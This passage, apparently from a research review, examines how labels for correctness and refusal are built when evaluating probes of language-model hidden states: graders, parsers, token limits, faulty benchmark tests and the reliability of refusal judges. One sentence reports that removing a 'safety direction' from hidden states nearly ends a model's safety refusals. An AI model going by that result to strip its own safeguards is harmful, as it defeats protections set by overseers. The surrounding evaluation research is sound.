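Length can also be a real sign of a wrong answer. With judge labels and five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. But in Santilli and colleagues' study, length ranked last under judge labels. Their prompt asked for a single brief but complete sentence, so answer lengths may have varied too little to be useful. Removing everything related to length from a probe could therefore remove real information as well as bias.

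*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* shows how much a method's ranking can depend on the researcher's choice of grader. For each method, it picks the grader that favors that method most and counts how often the method then ranks in the top three. It also finds that different versions of ROUGE often agree closely. Agreement from a second version of ROUGE is therefore weak evidence for a result, because the two versions probably make the same mistakes.

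None of these experiments replaced the labels of a pre-generation probe. The detectors in the table all use the model's response, whereas a pre-generation probe has to infer length from the prompt, so ROUGE-L's errors might raise its score less.

### Answer parsers and length limits

A parser for math answers can reject a correct answer written in another form, such as 1/2 instead of 0.5, or mistake a number from the middle of the working for the final answer. GSM8K mostly avoids wrong rejections of this kind because its answers are whole numbers. The parser is more likely to pick up a number from the working when a response has no final answer.

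*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, by Jan Kirin, measures how often a token limit led to correct answers being labeled wrong. Kirin's model runs the same layers several times for each token. On 600 GSM8K test problems with four answers each, 60.6% of the 2,400 answers counted as correct under a limit of 224 new tokens. Regenerating the answers with a limit of 448 showed that the model could get another 747 right, which was most of those labeled wrong. If all the accepted answers were correct, the original procedure had rejected about 34% of correct answers.

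Changing the parser's rule had little effect on the labels for these problems. Kirin normally searched for answer formats in a fixed order. Taking the earliest match in any format instead changed 5 of 1,863 labels, and 4 of 6,514 in a larger run.

Responses without a recognizable answer are a bigger problem. On a synthetic logic task, a quarter of the responses to the first 170 questions had no recognizable answer, usually because they ran out of tokens, and Kirin excluded them. Of the rest, 89% were correct. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower accuracy to 67%, and three-quarters of the failures would be responses without an answer. As with Di Cicco's coding tasks, a probe could then score well by predicting which responses will be long.

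Leaving out responses that lack an answer also causes a problem, because they aren't a random sample. Hidden states computed on the prompt and the reasoning predicted which responses these would be, with an AUROC of 0.713.

### First or last final answer

Kirin's model often kept writing after giving its final answer and sometimes gave another one. The original parser used the last. Switching to the first changed 77 of 1,745 labels on the logic task, or 4.4%, and had a large effect on one of the predictors:

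| Predictor | AUROC, last final answer | AUROC, first final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.758 | 0.777 |
| Text reader, fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 | 0.523 |
| Text reader, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.617 |
| Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.523 |

All of these methods use the first 48 tokens of the response, so none is a pre-generation predictor. The two text readers are language models that are given the prompt and those 48 tokens, and the probe uses hidden states for the same text. Token confidence is based on the probabilities of the 48 tokens.

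With the original labels, DeBERTa does as well as the hidden-state probe, which suggests that the probe uses only information visible in the text. Changing fewer than 5% of the labels reverses this conclusion, because DeBERTa is then close to chance and the probe seems to use information that the text doesn't show.

It can do so because wrong answers are rare. The held-out questions had 45 wrong answers under the original rule and 29 under the new one, which is below the minimum of 30 that Kirin had set in advance. Many of the answers originally marked wrong came from responses that had first given the right answer. DeBERTa may have been good at spotting responses that would go on too long, but that is a guess.

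DeBERTa's low score is probably not reliable on its own. With 29 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of at least ±0.11, and Kirin trained each reader with only one random seed. A second experiment, with 1,164 harder questions, used the first final answer from the start. DeBERTa scored 0.701 and the hidden-state probe scored 0.683. Text readers can therefore predict the first final answer about as well as the probe, at least with more data.

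The right rule depends on the purpose. If an application stops the model at its first final answer, the label should use that answer. If users see the full response and rely on its conclusion, the last answer may be better. Saving the full responses lets researchers regrade them under both rules with little extra work, and report how many labels change and how much the probe's score changes.

### Faulty unit tests

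Unit tests avoid the problems of string matching, but they can accept incorrect code if they cover too few cases and reject correct code if they check details the task never specified.

The second kind of fault was common in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose the 138 because models often failed to solve them, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the full benchmark. The flawed problems found in the audit make up at least 16% of all 500.

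OpenAI estimated in 2026 that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks, are broken. This estimate covers the benchmark's tasks in general, while the 59.4% covers a subset chosen for being hard, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A task can also be broken without rejecting correct code.

Like a wrong reference, a faulty test can reject every correct sample for a problem, for example by requiring a function name that the task doesn't mention. Such problems look like very hard ones, so they accumulate among the problems that models fail. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original fix may use the expected function name and pass, so the label would partly reflect whether the model had memorized the solution.

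We can learn little from these figures about Di Cicco's labels, which came from LiveCodeBench. Its tasks are mostly programming puzzles that state exactly what the output should be, so its tests are less likely to fail a program for missing an unstated requirement. The greater risk may be that incorrect programs pass weak tests. Someone could estimate both error rates by reading a sample of programs that passed and a sample that failed.

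### Wrong and incomplete references

A reference answer can be incomplete or wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* mentions a question that asked for one element shown on a topographic map. The reference was "relief", but the model's answer, "elevation", was also right. A capable judge may accept "elevation" because the two words mean nearly the same thing here.

Comparing the grader with people may not reveal wrong references. Santilli and colleagues gave their annotators three texts, presumably the question, the model's answer and the reference, and told them they didn't need to answer the question themselves. People who work this way check whether two answers match, just as the judge does. If the reference is wrong, both will reject a correct answer, and the audit will count this as agreement. A high kappa therefore shows that the judge compares answers well, but its labels can still be wrong.

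To find wrong references, annotators need to look up the answer without seeing the reference. This takes much longer, but they can start with prompts where the model's responses all agree and the grader rejects them all. Comparing answers from several unrelated models would narrow the search further, since those models are less likely to share a mistake.

Synthetic tasks avoid the problem of wrong references. A program computes the references for Kirin's logic questions by checking every combination of true and false statements, so they are right unless the program has a bug. If a probe works equally well on such a task, wrong references can't explain its score, although length limits and parsing can still distort the labels, as they did for Kirin's questions.

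### Errors that a probe can recognize

A grader can agree closely with people and still make errors that cluster on prompts a probe can detect. The audits contain some signs of this. For Mistral without examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L rejected at least 80% of the judge-accepted answers on NQ-Open and at least 55% on TriviaQA. The best ROUGE-L threshold also differed between Santilli and colleagues' datasets. A probe trained on a mixture of datasets could therefore predict the labels better by detecting which dataset a question comes from. Neither study breaks down the errors by question type within a dataset, the breakdown that would matter for a probe trained on one dataset.

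Human marks can be used to test whether the grader's errors are related to what the probe reads. Among answers that people marked correct, the test compares the probe's scores for those the grader accepted with its scores for those the grader rejected. If the errors are unrelated to what the probe reads, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart should be close to 0.5. A value well above 0.5 means that the probe tends to give lower scores to correct answers the grader will reject. The same comparison among answers that people marked wrong tests whether false accepts are predictable.

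Existing audits are too small for this test to be precise. The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* wrongly rejected 24 correct answers and accepted 106, which would give a margin of error of about ±0.13. For a grader that wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, reducing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 2,700 correct answers marked by hand. A stronger judge could replace most of the human marking, but the test would then miss any errors that both graders make, including those caused by a wrong reference answer.

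## Labeling refusals

Unlike trivia answers, refusals cannot be checked against a reference answer, so their labels depend on what the researchers decide to count as refusing.

### What counts as a refusal

A model may decline to give dangerous instructions or respond that it doesn't know who won a prize last month. A system that acts on a probe's prediction usually has to tell these cases apart, because looking up documents can help with the question about the prize but not with the request for instructions.

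*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) labels what the model delivered separately from the reason it gave. The first label is full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. It doesn't depend on what the model says it will do, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task, or agree to the task and then don't do it. Non-compliant responses also get a label for the stated reason: inability, the provider's rules, ethics or none.

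Models also seem to represent refusals differently depending on the reason for them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took 11 kinds of prompt, from hate speech to questions with missing information. For each kind, they computed the direction from the average hidden state of ordinary prompts to the average for that kind. The cosine similarity between two such directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular) was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Removing the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. A linear probe trained only on safety refusals could therefore miss many other refusals.

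Several kinds of response need a rule before grading starts:

- The model gives part of what the user asked for. A yes-or-no label has to put this on one side or the other.
- The model says it can't help and then does the task, or does the task and adds a warning. By Li and colleagues' rule it complied both times. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, uses a "partial" label for limited help with caveats or warnings, so under his rubric the warning could change the label.
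- The model changes the subject or repeats the request. Li and colleagues count this as implicit non-compliance, and the judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) also counts echoes and irrelevant responses as refusals. A model that simply misunderstands a request would then look cautious.
- The response is empty. In 2% of Li and colleagues' cases, an error message showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. If the filter is separate from the model, the model's hidden state may contain little information about what it will do, so these cases need their own label.
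- The response hits the length limit. Kazei stopped at 64 tokens and Larsen at 512. A model that declines at first and complies later could get the label "refusal" under the shorter limit only.

Human annotators also find partial refusals the hardest to label. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators had an overall kappa of 0.84, but they agreed on only 49% of partial refusals, compared with 97% of refusals and 79% of compliant responses.

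Agreement on the reason varies even more. Li and colleagues' two annotators agreed perfectly on both the action and the reason in 100 responses, but they had co-written the paper and refined the categories together over three rounds of practice. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) used 13 categories, and its annotators were unanimous in only 27% of cases and chose four or more different categories in 10.2%. A probe that predicts the reason will probably need a few broad categories.

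### Labels taken from the prompt

Some studies label each prompt by its category instead of grading responses, so every harmful request counts as a refusal. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) tried to predict the type of response from the model's first-token probabilities, which the model computes from the hidden state at the last prompt token. They labeled all prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, as "Refusal" and prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as "Chat". They used the same labels for all seven models, regardless of how each model responded. The F1 score for refusals, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.987 and 0.999.

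A classifier could reach these scores by detecting harmful topics, even for a model that never refuses. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found refusal rates from 0% to 100% across 32 models given the same 631 harmful requests.

Two of Kainan and Zychlinski's observations suggest that the first-token probabilities reflect more than topic. A request for a cake recipe moved toward the refusal group when the system prompt forbade the model to give it. Some Alpaca prompts also fell near that group because they were missing necessary text, such as the sentence to translate. But these prompts are labeled "Chat", so the evaluation would count a correct prediction of "I can't do that" as an error.

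Even when refusal labels come from grading the model's responses, a probe can score well by detecting harmful topics instead of predicting refusals. Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the model refuses 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. A detector that outputs 1 for harmful topics and 0 for everything else has an AUROC of 1 against category labels and 0.88 against the model's behavior. Among the harmful prompts alone, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives them all the same output.

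The remedy is to test within each category or to balance the test set. Joad and colleagues built a set of 200 prompts, with 50 from each of four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered. They used it to test changes to the model's hidden states, but it would work equally well for testing a probe, since a topic detector scores 0.5 on it. Their 11 directions, however, came from prompt categories, so some of the differences between them may reflect topic.

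### Phrase lists, classifiers and judges

The grader that needs the least compute searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A classifier, such as WildGuard or the one from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, learns from labeled examples of refusals. A language-model judge follows written instructions, so researchers can change the definition of a refusal without collecting new training data.

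| Grader | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching, Quan and colleagues | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| Phrase matching, Joad and colleagues | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| SORRY-Bench classifier, Quan and colleagues | – | 0.80 |
| WildGuard classifier, Joad and colleagues | 96.3% | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge, Li and colleagues | 95.0% | 0.86 |

Results can be compared fairly only within a study, because the studies use different responses and definitions of refusal. In both studies that tested phrase matching, the trained classifier did better. It also did about as well as people can be expected to, judging by how well annotators agreed with each other. Quan and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.81, and Joad and colleagues' agreed on 89.7–95.3% of responses.

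Phrase matching mostly errs by missing refusals. In Quan and colleagues' sample of 200 responses, it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, most of them indirectly worded, and wrongly flagged only 4 other responses. If errors at these rates were unrelated to a probe's scores, even a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of at most 0.82 by the earlier formula. The sample came from 32 models, and a list of phrases that covers one model's usual refusals may miss another's. This could explain why phrase matching did better for Joad and colleagues, who studied three models.

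Raw agreement can also make a classifier look better than it is when most responses are refusals. The two-step classifier in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* was about 92% accurate, but 86% of the responses were refusals, so labeling every response a refusal would have been about 86% accurate.

Language-model judges disagree with each other more than the table might suggest. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku grade about 35,000 responses to harmful requests as refusal, partial or compliance. They agreed on 89.1%, with a kappa of 0.62. From his counts, kappa with only two labels would be 0.72 if partial responses counted as compliance and 0.55 if they counted as refusals. Some disagreements go beyond borderline cases, since Llama labeled as refusals 940 of the 2,915 responses that Claude labeled as compliance. Larsen had no human labels, so it isn't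 clear which judge was right.

### Refusals and wrong answers in Kazei's study

Kazei studied refusals for lack of knowledge and labeled them based on the model's answers. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers as correct, refusal or wrong, using a prompt that included the reference answer, other accepted answers and five worked examples.

At the last layer, the probe separated the 147 refusals from the 402 wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944 and an accuracy of 89.4%. Always predicting "wrong" would be right 73.2% of the time. Of four predictors that used only features of the question, the best used its words and word pairs and reached 82.0%. The hidden state therefore added 7.4 percentage points over that predictor.

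The model refused only post-cutoff questions, although it also failed on 156 questions about older events. So the label is closer to measuring whether the model treats a question as about events too recent for it to know, rather than whether it declines when it lacks an answer. A probe trained on this label may not work for other kinds of refusal.

Date detection alone doesn't explain the result, though. When Kazei used only the 393 refusals and wrong answers on post-cutoff questions, the probe was 87.0% accurate and the best question-based predictor was 77.4% accurate. This 9.6-point margin is larger than the margin in the full comparison.

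The margin depends more on the judge. The stricter second grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, disagreed with Qwen on 102 of the 784 labels. Kazei's breakdown of the disagreements gives these counts for refusals:

| | Second grader: refusal | Second grader: correct or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: refusal | 109 | 38 |
| Qwen: correct or wrong | 12 | 625 |

The second grader rejected 38 of Qwen's refusals, about a quarter, and labeled them all wrong answers. Kazei explains that the second grader treated answers Qwen considered hedging as fabrications. For example, Qwen counted "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury" as a refusal. The answer sounds like one, but it makes a false claim.

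With the second grader's labels, the probe's accuracy was 87.1%, and its margin over the word-based predictor fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. (The 7.7 differs from 7.4 because Kazei refitted that predictor.) The stricter labels contain fewer refusals, which left less room to improve on always predicting "wrong". But the probe also removed a smaller share of the word-based predictor's errors, 23% instead of 42%. About half of the original margin therefore depends on Qwen's broader labeling of refusals. The correctness probe's margin rose from 6.0 points to 9.8.

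If the second grader were right about all the disputed answers, and the errors in Qwen's labels were unrelated to the probe's scores, a perfect probe would have an AUROC of only 0.86. The measured AUROC was 0.944, so either Qwen was right about many of the disputed answers, or the probe gave high scores to the same answers that Qwen mistook for refusals. The latter could easily happen with false claims that open like refusals, since the probe picks up how the response is about to begin.

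Stronger evidence that hidden states predict refusals comes from Kazei's tests of Llama 3.2 3B. The model refused 62.9% of questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about both famous and obscure subjects, and 31.5% of those from TriviaQA. With equal numbers of refusals and other responses, the probe was 84.5% accurate on PopQA and 90.2% on TriviaQA, while the best question-based predictors reached 66.0% and 64.8%. Qwen3-1.7B graded these responses too, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

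### Why the first words are not enough

Labeling responses by their first words can mislabel answers as refusals, even though nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei took 30 post-cutoff questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed the prompt-final hidden state toward refusal. With the strongest push, every response opened with refusal vocabulary, but the judge counted only 30% as refusals. Forcing the first word to be "As", without changing the hidden state, gave 37%, and forcing "No" gave 27%. The other responses mostly went on to answer the question, for example by naming the wrong director after "As of 2024". With only 30 questions, the 95% interval for the 37% runs from about 20% to 56%.

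These figures overstate the error for ordinary responses, because the model had not been about to refuse these questions. In a comparison sample without any intervention, 3 of the 30 wrong answers and all 30 refusals began with refusal vocabulary. If the same 10% rate held for all 246 wrong answers to post-cutoff questions, labeling responses by their first word would add about 25 false refusals to the 147.

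Other models could produce more labeling errors. All 12 of Llama 3.2 3B's wrong answers to post-cutoff questions opened with refusal wording such as "I'm not aware of" before committing to an answer, so they could be mistaken for refusals. With Gemma 2 2B, the word list would miss many refusals, since only 53% of a sample began with a word on it.

First-word labels would also make a probe look better than it is, because the model computes the first token from the same last-layer hidden state that the probe reads. A high AUROC would be weak evidence that the probe can predict how the response ends.

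### Repeating the same request

Larsen measured how stable refusals are by sending 876 harmful requests to four models, at four temperatures with five seeds each. Across all 20 runs, 18–28% of the requests got more than one of his three labels, depending on the model. The table gives the share that got more than one label across the five seeds at a single temperature, with Claude as the judge:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
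|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Many of these flips involve partial responses, so the flip rate depends on how those responses are labeled. Over all 20 runs, the average flip rate was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% if partial responses count as compliance, and 11.4% if they count as refusals.

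Flip rates also grow with the number of runs, so they don't measure how often a single label is wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of the five seeds 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Both figures are somewhat too high because the majority includes the response being tested. For example, if there are two possible labels and the model refuses a request 60% of the time, this method would give an average agreement of 70% instead of 60%.

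About 125 requests in the whole set were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of their 20 labels agreed. About 100 of these were among the 112 requests for copyrighted text, and none were among the 15 requests about self-harm. (The counts by topic add up to slightly more than the total, so these figures are approximate.) Extra samples would therefore improve the labels mainly for topics where the model has no firm policy, and a probe could predict which requests are unstable partly from the topic.

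Some flips come from the judge, Claude. Larsen found that Qwen2.5 7B produced identical text in all five greedy runs for 154 requests, but Claude still gave 9 of them mixed labels. If that rate held for all 876 requests, the judge would account for about 51 of this model's 81 flips at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 1 of 643 such requests got mixed labels. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. Grading a sample of identical responses twice would measure this noise with few extra judge calls.

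*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports smaller changes under greedy decoding. Only 12–58% of responses were identical between runs, depending on the model, but the refusal verdict changed in 1.0–4.3% of cases. These changes nearly canceled out in the average results.

A system that may answer the same request many times needs a different label. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way to preserve a model's greedy refusals at high temperatures, takes prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding and samples ten responses to each. It counts the prompts with at least one coherent response that isn't a refusal, as judged by two of three graders. The share of such prompts rises with temperature. This is pass@10 applied to compliance. It is a strict test of refusal because a model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time would fail it about 40% of the time. The response must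 be coherent because at high temperatures a model can produce nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor an answer.
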